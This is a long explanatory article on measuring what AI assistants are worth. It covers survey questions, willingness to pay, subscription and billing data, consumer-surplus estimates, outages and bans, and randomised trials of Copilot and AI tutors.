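A good survey starts with everyone who has ever had access to the product, including people who stopped using it, and reports how many did not answer. It also asks about particular tasks soon after people have done them:

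| Common question | Better question |
|---|---|
| How satisfied are you with the assistant? | What did you last use it for, and did you use the result? |
| How much time does it save you each day? | How long did that task take, including checking and corrections? |
| Has it made you more productive? | Would you have done the task without it? If so, what would you have left undone to make time for it? |
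| Would you recommend it? | Now that you have tried both assistants, which would you keep? |
| Why do you like it? | If you stopped using it, what made you stop? |

The evaluators can then time a random sample of the same tasks with and without the assistant, to see how far users' answers are from the measurements. Asking users again a few weeks later would help with flattering or mistaken answers from the assistant, because by then Tom may have found out what the rent on his café would be.

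A survey's sample size and wording matter too. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of its own staff in a report on AI risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions lacked detail. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

Staff will answer more freely if their managers can't see what they wrote. An outside body could collect the answers and give the employer only totals for groups large enough to hide individuals. It should also promise that nobody will lose or keep a licence because of their answers. METR recommends surveying managers as well, since they may judge the value of their staff's work more accurately than the staff do. Managers can give their views without seeing anyone else's.

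## Look for free choice and willingness to pay

People's choices are better evidence than their survey answers when they have real alternatives and something to lose. Suppose Priya's employer gives her two assistants and requires her to use at least one. If she mostly uses the first, she prefers it to the second, but both could be nearly worthless to her. If the employer drops the requirement and she keeps using the first assistant, it is worth the effort to her. If the employer then stops paying and she subscribes for $20 a month, it is worth at least $20 a month to her. And if she would refuse $60 to go without it for a month but accept $70, it is worth between $60 and $70 a month to her.

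Each step gives an observer more information than the one before, but the last is the strongest evidence only if Priya's answer has consequences. A real payment of $20 is better evidence than a hypothetical refusal of $60.

### Which assistant people pick

PYMNTS, a publisher that covers payments and technology, surveyed 2,663 American consumers in April 2026 and published two articles about the results in June. *The AI You're Given vs. the AI You Chose*, by PYMNTS's chief executive, Karen Webster, argued that people prefer ChatGPT to the Copilot their employers supply. *Employees Say Claude Is the AI They Can't Work Without* ranked assistants by how much their users depend on AI at work.

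| Assistant | Share of workers using AI who use it at work | Share of its work users who call AI essential or a significant help |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73% | 71% |
| Gemini | 55% | 71% |
| Copilot | 47% | 74% |
| Claude | 21% | 81% |
| Perplexity | not given | 79% |
| Meta AI | not given | 76% |

The first ranking would show preference only if all these workers could use every assistant. Anyone can open ChatGPT in a browser unless their employer blocks it, but Copilot in Word needs a licence. If 60% of the workers had access to Copilot, the 47% who used it would be 78% of those with access. Webster also cited personal use among iPhone owners, where ChatGPT led Copilot by 83% to 33%. But those figures count everyone who had used a platform in the past year, so someone who tried both and settled on Copilot is counted as a user of both.

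The survey found that 78% of people whose employer supplies an AI tool also use it for personal tasks. This may not be a free choice, because 62% do so during working hours, when the employer's tool could be the only one on the computer. The 44% who use it after hours are better evidence, though they may be continuing with what they know. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise Gives AI Models a Path to Consumer Loyalty* explained the result this way.

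The second ranking is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. The survey asked whether AI in general was essential or made people more productive, and a worker who finds AI a significant help may still be able to work without Claude. Someone who uses both Claude and ChatGPT counts in both rows. Among AI users who did not use Claude, the share was 66%, lower than for any assistant in the table, probably because people who use several assistants tend to depend on AI more. PYMNTS acknowledged that workers who seek out Claude may have cared more about productivity to begin with.

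According to Product Impact Pod's *Microsoft's Copilot Problem Isn't Adoption. It's Coerced Adoption*, a survey by the research firm Recon Analytics found that 76% of employees with access to both Copilot and ChatGPT choose ChatGPT. Limiting the comparison to people who have both removes the biggest flaw in the PYMNTS figures. But Product Impact Pod did not give the survey question's wording, the number of people who had both, or what counted as choosing. Many of these employees probably knew ChatGPT first, and an employer may make a tool available without approving it for confidential files.

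Second-hand accounts also disagree about another Recon figure, Copilot's fall from 18.8% to 11.5%. Product Impact Pod called it a share of paid subscribers, while the company blog ccklay called it a preference among 150,000 American users between July 2025 and January 2026. A sample that large makes chance an unlikely explanation for the fall, but it doesn't show what the percentage measures.

Microsoft's data point the other way. *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* (Holmes, The Information, November 2026) reported how much people use Anthropic's features for working with Claude inside Microsoft's programs. Seyfferth (2026), in *Microsoft-Daten*, summarised the finding as Claude failing to match Copilot in Word, Excel and Outlook. But the data come from the company that sells Copilot, and they were reported a week after Anthropic's new business products had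 unsettled Microsoft's investors.

Microsoft's figures are still useful, because Microsoft can observe what happens inside Office, while PYMNTS relied on people's memories. But Copilot is built into Office and Claude has to be added, so the comparison favours Copilot. Someone who writes a report in Claude's own app and pastes it into Word would also not appear as a Claude user. Microsoft's and PYMNTS's results could both be right if workers use ChatGPT or Claude for research and Copilot for email.

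Copilot and Claude also overlap. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* that Copilot users can select Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models. A worker who does so has chosen both Microsoft's product and Anthropic's model. According to Millward, 90% of Copilot queries go through an automatic mode that selects the model, so few people make that choice.

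Some analysts use demographics to infer whether people chose a product freely. Morning Consult's *Microsoft Copilot Is at a Make-or-Break Moment* found that active use of Copilot had risen 3 percentage points among AI users with incomes under $50,000, while Claude had gained 9 points among those earning over $100,000. It concluded that people who actively choose between assistants were leaving Copilot. But income is a poor measure of active choice. Well-paid professionals may prefer Claude because they do different work, and someone earning $40,000 may have compared several assistants.

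An employer could run a much better test by giving 200 workers both assistants, approving both for the same files and putting both buttons in the same place in Word. If 140 of them were doing most of their work with the same one after two months, that would be strong evidence that they preferred it, but it would not show whether either assistant was worth its price.

### When the requirement or the subsidy ends

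The end of a subsidy is a harder test than the end of a mandate, because people must also decide whether to pay.

Suppose a phone company gives 1,000 customers a free year of an assistant that normally costs $20 a month, and 600 of them use it. When the year ends, 90 choose to pay. Those 90 expect at least $20 of benefit a month. The other 510 may have found it useless, valued it at only $15, or moved to a free rival that is nearly as good. The company did have 600 users, but most of them would not pay the normal price.

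If the offer renews automatically, the number of people still paying after several months is better evidence of value than the number who paid once. The company might charge 300 people in the first month, many of whom had forgotten about the offer. By the fourth month, those who didn't want it have had several bills to remind them.

Use can also fall because an employer withdraws a product. In October 2026, The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude* reported that two of Anthropic's biggest customers were cutting their employees' use of its products. Kanchwala's *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* reported that Meta's Claude Code users fell from about 60,000 to 30,000. Both companies were steering staff towards their own tools, so the fall is weak evidence of whether programmers liked Claude Code. The number of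 programmers who asked for it back, or paid for it themselves to use on their own projects, would be more informative.

### Paying with their own money

Unlike a workplace seat, a personal subscription is paid for by the person who benefits from it. Surveys often miss this difference by asking only whether someone has a paid subscription. In one large survey of AI users, a quarter said yes, but the question counted subscriptions paid for by employers. In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI improved on this by asking workers whether the subscription they used most for work was free, supplied by their employer, paid for personally, or both supplied and paid for personally. The last group is especially interesting because these workers spend their own money even though their employer already provides an assistant.

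An earlier Epoch AI survey, in March 2026, grouped workers by who paid for their AI subscriptions. Among employed AI users on free plans, 38% used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The share was 58% among those who paid for their own subscriptions and 76% among those whose employers provided them. The 76% could reflect employers' rules, or employers giving licences to the staff most likely to need them. The 58% is better evidence that workers value AI in their jobs, though some of them may be paying mainly for personal use.

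The renewal rate shows what people think of a product after they have used it, provided the seller follows the same group of subscribers over time. Suppose 1,000 people subscribe in January and 400 still pay in December, while 900 others join during the year and remain. The seller can report 30% growth, to 1,300 subscribers, even though the renewal rate for January's subscribers was only 40%. That rate would be low for a product people expect to use every week, but reasonable for one they bought to help with a single college application.

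Counting who pays for a product leaves out people who cannot afford it. A student who would have to skip meals to pay $20 for an assistant may gain more from it than an executive who can easily afford it.

### What company spending shows

A company's spending is better evidence of value than its number of seats, because a firm that pays $300,000 a year for AI has given up something else it could have bought. But spending still reflects the buyer's forecast. An executive who expects AI to save every worker an hour a day will approve the same bill whether or not it saves any time.

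Buyers can change their minds about a product for reasons unrelated to its quality. Kanchwala reported that Microsoft had cut its planned $1 billion of annual spending on Anthropic's technology by a third. Microsoft sells a rival to Anthropic's assistant, Claude, so it has reasons to spend less on Claude that a hospital or a bank does not have.

A renewal is more informative when the buyer could easily have left. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* found in July 2026 that 36% of the largest companies were open to replacing a main AI platform within a year. If those companies compare several products and then renew, that will be good evidence that at least the buyers are satisfied. The other companies might renew because they are satisfied or because moving thousands of people to another platform would cost too much.

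In 2026 Microsoft began charging for some AI use by the task, on top of the price of each seat. This makes spending more informative about value. A worker with a flat-price seat may ask an assistant for a report worth 50 cents to the firm, since the request adds nothing to the bill. Under usage-based billing, each extra task adds to the bill, so a firm that watches its spending has a reason to drop tasks that are worth less than they cost.

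Copilot's paid tasks use credits that cost one cent each. A weekly status update takes up to 300 credits, or $3. A briefing document, a spreadsheet and a presentation for the same meeting together take up to 700, or $7. Administrators can set a budget for the whole firm, a group or one person. But the worker who starts a $7 task pays nothing and may not know what it will cost.

GitHub Copilot moved to usage-based billing in the quarter from April to June 2026. In July, Microsoft told investors that business seats had continued to grow and that Copilot revenue had "accelerated over 60% quarter-over-quarter", presumably meaning that it rose by that much. Customers' willingness to keep buying under the new prices is real evidence of demand.

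The revenue figure alone is weaker evidence, because a price change can raise revenue without any increase in use. Suppose 100 programmers each pay $20 a month. Prices then change so that the 70 light users still pay $20, but the 30 heavy users pay $60 for the same work as before. Revenue rises 60%, from $2,000 to $3,200, although nobody uses the product more. The heavy users did show that they would pay $60 rather than stop, but firms on annual contracts or in the middle of a project may need months to leave.

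Use after the change is a better test. In October, Microsoft said that credit use by GitHub's AI agents had more than doubled. If Microsoft was comparing with the previous quarter, timing may explain part of the increase, because billing began during that quarter and might have covered only its last few weeks. If credit use keeps rising through full quarters at the same prices, that will be much stronger evidence that customers find the agents worth paying for. Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, expected customers outside programming to adopt usage-based pricing more slowly.

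Metered pricing can also discourage valuable use. Nicole Herskowitz, a Microsoft executive, argued that when every task has a price, "companies may ration access and only some people get to use AI." A manager who cannot tell in advance which $3 tasks will save an hour may block all of them. Low spending under metered pricing is therefore weaker evidence of low value than high spending is of high value.

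### Making the answers count

A person's decision to buy or not buy a product at a given price shows only whether it is worth more or less than that price to them. Researchers can find out how much more by asking people how much they would accept to give it up.

Questions about what people would give up for a product are easy to answer carelessly when the answers have no consequences. Microsoft asked early users of Copilot whether they would rather have it or a free lunch at work once a month, and 88% preferred Copilot. If a lunch costs $15, this suggests that most of them valued Copilot at $15 a month or more, but they didn't have to give up a lunch to choose it.

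*How much is social media worth?* used auctions in which people bid the amount they would need to be paid to give up Facebook. The lowest bidder wins, stops using Facebook, and receives the second-lowest bid, so each person's best strategy is to bid their true price. Suppose Dan would need $30 to stop for a month, and the others bid $45, $60 and $90. If he bids $30, he wins and gets $45, a gain of $15. If he bids $50 in the hope of more money, the person who bid $45 wins and Dan gets nothing. Bidding less than $30 is risky too, because if someone else bid $20, he could win and receive only $20.

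Researchers can use the same principle to find what people would pay. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people talked to four AI models and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one model at random. Anyone who had bid at least what the service cost to provide could buy it at that cost, so someone who bid £5 for a subscription that cost £2 would pay £2. Because a higher bid could not raise the price, people who bid less than they were willing to pay only risked missing a subscription they would have bought. The researchers explained this to participants and tested their understanding.

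It is harder to measure what a tool is worth to workers when their employers pay for it. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) describes a solution, which is to offer people a choice between two jobs with different pay. If a worker chooses a writing job at $19 an hour with an AI assistant over the same job at $20 without one, the assistant is worth at least $1 an hour to them. The reason could be that it makes the job easier, even if the employer gets no more work.

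### What generative AI is worth to its users

The largest estimates use a simpler method, which *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) explored for other digital products. Researchers offer each person one randomly chosen amount of money to give up a product for a month. The person answers yes or no, which is easier than naming a price. Combining thousands of answers shows what share of users would keep the product at each amount.

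Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, reported the results of a survey of 2,000 American users at the end of 2024. It asked about giving up all generative AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The average value is the area under the curve formed by the answers, because a person who needs $20 to stop would refuse every offer from zero to $20. Joining the published points with straight lines gives each range's contribution:

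| Offer for one month | Share who would keep AI | Added to the average since the previous offer |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.78 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.07 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.94 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.76 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.34 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.55 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.63 |

The total is $98 a month, the average Collis reported. Half of it comes from the range between $150 and $400, where the curve depends on answers to only two offers. Yet 44% of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for $1. The average therefore combines a minority who valued AI very highly with many users who valued it little.

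Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues repeated the exercise in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), with about 1,500 people in July 2025 and about 1,900 in March 2026. Their offers ranged from $1 to $500. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* added a survey from July 2026.

| Survey | Average value per user per month | Median | American users | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
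| End of 2024 | $98 | just over $3 | 82 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | slightly lower than in March | not given | higher than in March | $183 billion |

These totals are far larger than what users pay. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson compare the $97 billion with about $7 billion of American revenue from generative AI in 2024. On this evidence, AI assistants are very valuable to consumers as a whole, and most of that value is not captured in sellers' revenue.

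The total value people get from AI does not always grow in proportion to the number of users. Between the first two surveys, the average value per user did not change, so the whole increase in the total came from more people using AI. By March 2026, the average had risen by 27%. Over the next four months, the number of users grew but the average fell slightly. New users may get less from AI than earlier users, in which case growth in the number of users overstates the growth in total value.

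Frequency of use was the strongest predictor of value. With other differences held constant, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that regular users' median value was $36.90 a month higher than infrequent users'. Having a paid subscription was associated with only $2.90 more, perhaps because some of those subscriptions belonged to employers. This is a good reason to publish how many days people use an assistant. It does not show that forcing someone to use an assistant more often would make it worth more to them, and habit may lead some frequent users to put a high price on stopping.

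### One assistant or all of them

The surveys asked about every AI tool at once, so the results cannot show what any single product is worth. Suppose Sam would want $120 to go a month without AI. He might give up ChatGPT for $5 if he could keep Gemini, or Gemini for $5 if he could keep ChatGPT. Those values add up to $10, although he would want $120 to give up both.

Competition between similar products is good for Sam, but it makes each seller easier to replace. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, or between people who used one tool and people who used several. They suggested the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. A seller with half the market therefore can't claim half the $172 billion as the benefit of its own product.

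A better survey would ask some people about giving up one assistant while keeping its rivals, and others about giving up all of them. An investor who wants to know whether customers would accept a price rise needs the answers about one assistant, while a government deciding whether to restrict AI assistants as a whole needs the answers about all of them.

### Are the hypothetical answers too high or too low?

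Nobody in the surveys by Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to stop using AI, so respondents could give any answer without consequence. This is hard to correct for because the error can go in either direction. Collis reported that values for Facebook from choices with real consequences were 3.5 times the hypothetical ones. *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?* (2022) found the opposite for slower computers. People said they would want $11.32 a day to accept a 10% slowdown, but accepted $2.27 when the offer was real.

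The Facebook ratio would turn the March 2026 average of $124.50 into about $436 a month, and the slowdown ratio would turn it into about $25. Neither ratio necessarily applies to AI, but the gap between the results shows how uncertain the size of the benefit is, even if there is little doubt that it exists.

A real offer of money to stop using ChatGPT suggests that the survey answers may be too low. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,895 of the 7,900 American ChatGPT users screened, or 37%, were willing to go without AI assistants for $40 a week, or about $173 a month. In Collis's survey, 72% said they would give up all AI tools for a month for $150.

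The comparison is only suggestive because the two groups differed. The survey covered all kinds of AI users, including people who hardly used it, while Zhao and colleagues recruited people whose main assistant was ChatGPT. Some may also have refused because they did not want to take part in a long study.

The study does show what researchers must do to make such an offer real. Of the people who qualified, 625 took part, and the researchers randomly assigned them to stop for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. People assigned to two weeks received $80 only if they complied. Of those who finished the study, 81% complied fully.

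Two weeks after the break, these people reported using AI less than the one-day group did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time spent. Their return is evidence that ChatGPT was worth something to them, although a strong habit could also have brought them back.

### Outages and bans

When an assistant becomes unavailable to everyone, researchers can see what people lose without recruiting volunteers. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared programmers on GitHub in Italy, which temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, with programmers in countries without a ban. The productivity of novices fell by 15.2%, while more experienced programmers showed no significant change.

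That is better evidence of benefit than a count of Italian users, which could not have distinguished novices who depended on ChatGPT from experts who could do without it. But the effect of a sudden ban also includes disruption. Novices had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned, which is surprising if its absence was the only cause. They may have abandoned projects during the ban, or something else may have affected them. The tools have also changed a lot since 2023, so the 15.2% does not describe today's assistants.

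An outage can make a product seem less valuable than it is if people have learned from using it. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* describes customer-service staff who used an AI system that suggested answers. When the system failed, they still did better than colleagues who had never had it. A manager who saw only that their work held up might have decided that the system was useless, when it had taught them answers they remembered.

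The loss also depends on how long the interruption lasts. In a two-hour outage, most people can postpone their work or open a rival assistant, so they lose little. Over several months, they would face all the tasks that no other method does well. Researchers should record which substitutes people use.

### Benefits and harms to other people

Even a perfect measure of what users would accept covers only the benefits they know and care about. In the $80 experiment, people who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely compared with the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and met more people in person. Participants may not have expected this. Most of those who stopped for two weeks had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had begun asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI.

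If users do not realise that an assistant is replacing some of their conversations, the price they put on it will be too high. The experiment found no significant change in the hours people worked, but it did not measure how much they got done. Every participant had also agreed to stop using AI in return for $40 a week, so the results may not apply to people who value it more than that.

A friend or colleague who answers a user's question may enjoy the conversation or resent the interruption, but the user's price includes neither reaction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues left effects on other people out of their totals, along with the profits of AI companies. A teacher may spend an evening checking essays for invented references, but her students don't count that time when they value their AI assistants. A doctor who uses an assistant to write clearer instructions may help hundreds of patients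 while valuing it only for the ten minutes it saves her.

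## Look for effects on results

A worker may pay for an assistant that doesn't increase her employer's sales, and a student may enjoy one that teaches him little. To find out whether a product improves sales, grades or output, researchers have to measure those results and estimate what they would have been without the product.

### Why users and non-users are not comparable

Comparing people who use an AI assistant with people who don't can be misleading, because the two groups usually differ in other ways. Suppose a firm's assistant has no effect, and the 40 most ambitious of its 100 salespeople choose to use it. They each sell $110,000 of goods a month, and the others each sell $100,000. The firm can truthfully report that AI users sell 10% more, but they also sold 10% more before the assistant arrived. The comparison can also make a useful assistant look harmful, if the people who struggle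 most are the ones who turn to it for help.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of about 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona who had access to Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. A gain of that size would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, equated it with three extra months of learning. But Barshay points out that the students who practised more may have been keener on maths to begin with. Teachers also chose which students to give problems to, so Goblins may not have caused the higher scores. Accelerate hopes to commission a randomised trial to find out whether it did.

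Workforce-monitoring data need the same caution. ActivTrak sells software that records which programs employees use and for how long, so it can compare the working days of AI users with those of their colleagues. These records are more reliable than people's memories, but they can't show whether AI caused a difference. Even when the same person's habits change after they start using AI, the cause may be something else, such as a promotion that brought both new work and a reason to try the tool. The records also measure activity rather than output, so an extra hour in a spreadsheet could mean more analysis or more time correcting the assistant's mistakes. ActivTrak also benefits when employers conclude that they need to monitor AI use.

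### How random access solves the problem

A randomised trial assigns access by chance. If a firm draws lots to decide which workers get an assistant, the two groups will be about equally ambitious, skilled and busy on average. If their output later differs by more than chance would explain, the offer of the assistant caused the difference.

Some people who get the offer will ignore it, and some who don't get it will find an assistant elsewhere. Researchers should still compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, because looking only at actual users brings back the original problem, which is that users choose themselves. Researchers can then adjust for the difference in use between the two groups.

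Suppose 20% of workers use AI without an offer and 60% use it with one, and average output is 2% higher in the group that got the offer. The effect on the people whom the offer induced to use AI is:

2% ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 5%

Of every 100 workers, 20 would use AI either way and 40 would not use it even with the offer. The offer changes nothing for those 60, so the whole gain comes from the 40 who use AI only if offered it. If each worker produces 100 units without the offer, the total is 10,000. With the offer, the total is 10,200, so those 40 workers produce an average of five extra units each.

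A firm deciding whether to make the offer needs the 2%, because that is the gain it will get across its whole staff. The 5% is the gain for people who use the tool because of the offer. Neither figure measures the gain for the 20 keen workers who use AI with or without the offer, which may be much larger.

The division is valid only if the offer affects output solely through use of the tool and discourages nobody from using AI. Suppose the offer came with a training day that taught everyone to organise their files, which raised output by 1% whether or not they used the tool. The tool would then account for only the remaining 1%, and its effect on the people induced to use it would be 2.5%.

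### Copilot at 66 companies

Microsoft tested Microsoft 365 Copilot in a randomised trial during its first year on sale. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of the workers were randomly chosen to receive Copilot, and firms did not require them to use it. Over 90% of the workers given a licence tried it at least once in six months, but the average licence holder used it in only 41% of weeks. Firm averages ranged from 6.3% to 75%.

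Microsoft's software recorded how the workers spent their time:

| Hours per week | Before the trial | Effect of getting a licence | Estimated effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Time in blocks without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Teams meetings | 5.2 | No significant change | No significant change |

Regular use here means using Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The figures imply that a licence raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points. The last column uses the same division as before, and 1.3 ÷ 0.36 is about 3.6 hours. This assumes that people who used Copilot less often saved no time. If they saved some, the method counts their savings as regular users' savings, and 3.6 hours is too high. The 1.3 hours does not depend on that assumption.

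The second row adds little to the first. It counts blocks of at least half an hour without email during the working day, so it tends to rise when people spend less time on email.

Workers used Copilot most often in Teams, where it can summarise meetings, yet their time in meetings did not change. They used it less in Outlook, where it saved them more than an hour a week. Anyone who relied on a count of users by program would therefore have looked for time savings in the wrong program. Copilot may still have made meetings easier, for example by taking notes, but a worker cannot shorten a meeting alone. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers changed what they could without their colleagues' agreement.

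The trial is strong evidence that Copilot reduced time spent on email, but much weaker evidence about output. Workers replied to about as many email conversations as before and finished about as many documents. They took less time to finish documents that several people worked on, an estimated 25% less for regular users. Dillon and colleagues had no clear measure of productivity and could not see what people wrote, so an employer can't tell from this trial what it gained from the hours saved. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which had an interest in a good result, though random assignment limits how much that could have affected the comparison.

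### Time saved and pay in Denmark

If AI makes workers more productive, their pay might eventually rise. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) looked for this effect in Denmark by linking a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accountancy, teaching and software development.

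Employers made a large difference to how much workers used chatbots. Where employers did nothing to promote them, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily. In the workplaces that did all three, 19% said they saved more than an hour a day.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users' pay and hours did not change relative to those of similar non-users after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day, or among those who reported large productivity gains.

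This was a comparison of trends, like the one between MedTech's branches, not a randomised trial. Users' and non-users' pay had moved in similar ways before ChatGPT, which makes the comparison more credible. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they relied only on differences in use that came from employers' policies.

The result rules out large pay rises but not modest benefits. An earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), estimated the average time saving at 3%. If workers turned all of that time into extra output and employers passed on a third of its value, pay would rise by only 1%, which is within the study's margin of error. Workers may also benefit from easier days, and employers may keep the gains, neither of which would appear in pay records.

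The survey also found that AI created new tasks for some workers, which a count of users would miss. About 35% of the tasks that directly involved AI were checking its output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Some of the extra work fell on people who had never used a chatbot. One in ten teachers who did not use AI reported new work because of it, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use. An employer that asks only AI users how much time they save will leave this work out.

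### Three AI tutors

Education is a good place to study the gap between use and benefit because schools already measure results with tests. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 show how far access, use and learning can diverge.

| Trial | What students did with the tutor | Effect of being assigned access |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, Google's Gemini | Used it for 15 hours on average over eight weeks | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
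| Tennessee, Khan Academy's Khanmigo | 96% tried it, but most seldom asked it for help | Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year |
| University of Maryland, a course assistant | About 15% used it at least once | Grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course |

Google's trial, reported in *Teaching with Gemini*, covered 1,763 students in 48 classrooms at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, researchers randomly chose half of the maths classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which coaches students through problems. They asked teachers to use it in half of their weekly lessons, for a total of 12 hours. Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* reported an average of 15 hours and equated the gain of 0.26 standard deviations with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries.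 That comparison sounds extraordinary partly because typical progress is slow, at an implied 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. Still, the gain would take an average student to about the 60th percentile, which is a lot for eight weeks.

The students used Gemini because their teachers told them to, so the 15 hours alone would have been poor evidence of value. The test scores show that the lessons worked. But the other classes had ordinary lessons, so the trial can't show whether maths software without AI would have done as well.

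*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students who were behind in maths attended short daily remedial sessions. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to practise on Khan Academy, a learning website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The tutor gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial lessons, which often included other software.

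Students used the website a good deal but largely ignored the tutor. The median student messaged Khanmigo on a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 14.5% of students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly one- or two-word answers and clicks on suggested prompts. The gains were close to what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI, so most of the improvement probably came from the practice. A seller could still have truthfully announced that 96% of students had used its AI tutor and that their scores had risen.

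In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Khan, preferred a larger number from the same paper, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations. This estimates the effect of taking part for a full year, while the smaller figures average over everyone assigned, including students who left the remedial programme as they improved. Both are legitimate estimates of different effects, but neither separates Khanmigo's effect from that of the practice that came with it.

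A better test of an AI tutor is to give the same exercises to students with and without it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* did this with more than 6,000 students in one school district, comparing AI help with the standard software. It reports that students with AI attempted fewer questions and progressed more slowly, but were more accurate on the attempts they made. Someone who judged the tutor by the number of questions attempted would have thought it was holding students back.

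Getting students to use an AI tutor more does not guarantee that they will learn more. In the two trials described in *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the elementary-school students left to work alone never opened an AI literacy platform during the time set aside for it. Encouragement from human tutors added one to four minutes of use a week but did not raise achievement, though the increase may have been too small to matter.

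### A result too large for the number of users

The Maryland trial had the most worrying result and is the hardest to interpret. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. The university's provost had asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would add the assistant to their classes. Grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations where the researchers could compare sections of the same course, and by a less certain 0.29 across all courses. Students' recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

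Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, drew attention to how few students had used the assistant. Only about 15% of those with access had opened it even once, and about 40% of these had only one session. Dividing the effect across all courses by the difference in use gives:

−0.29 ÷ 0.15 = −1.9 standard deviations

If the offer affected grades only by getting students to use the assistant, then using it would have moved an average user from the middle of the class to about the bottom 3%. That is not believable for a tool that many users opened only once. So the offer must have affected grades in some other way, or chance must explain much of the fall in grades.

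Instructors with the assistant may have changed how they taught, or students may have taken its arrival as permission to use other AI tools. Chance is also a bigger risk than you would expect from the number of students, because the researchers randomised 30 instructors rather than individual students. If a few strict markers were by chance in the group with the assistant, its grades would be lower. Bartanen considers many of the paper's main claims unsupported or wrong. The trial is still useful to the university because it gives no sign that adding this assistant to courses improved grades, but it is weak evidence that the assistant harmed the students who used it.

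Other trials have found benefits in higher education. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 science, technology and mathematics classes where instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. At Maryland, by contrast, only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students rather than answer directly. This may help explain the different results, though the trials differed in many other ways.

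Students can also misjudge what they have learned. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI during a study session raised test scores by 7.2 percentage points, from an average of 56.3% without it, but students did not rate their own knowledge any higher, so a survey would have missed the gain. Some of the gain may not have been learning, because students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, and the gain faded by a later test.

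The person who uses an AI tool may not be the person whose results matter. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reported on a randomised trial of AI in teaching in which students felt less motivated to learn. A school that counted only the hours its teachers saved would have considered the use of AI a success.

### From individual gains to company profits

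Investors care most about whether AI raises profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Of those who used AI in their own jobs, 80% said it had improved their productivity. But only 37% of respondents credited AI with any contribution to operating profit. That share was about the same as the year before, even though the share whose organisations were expanding AI across the business had risen from 38% to 44%.

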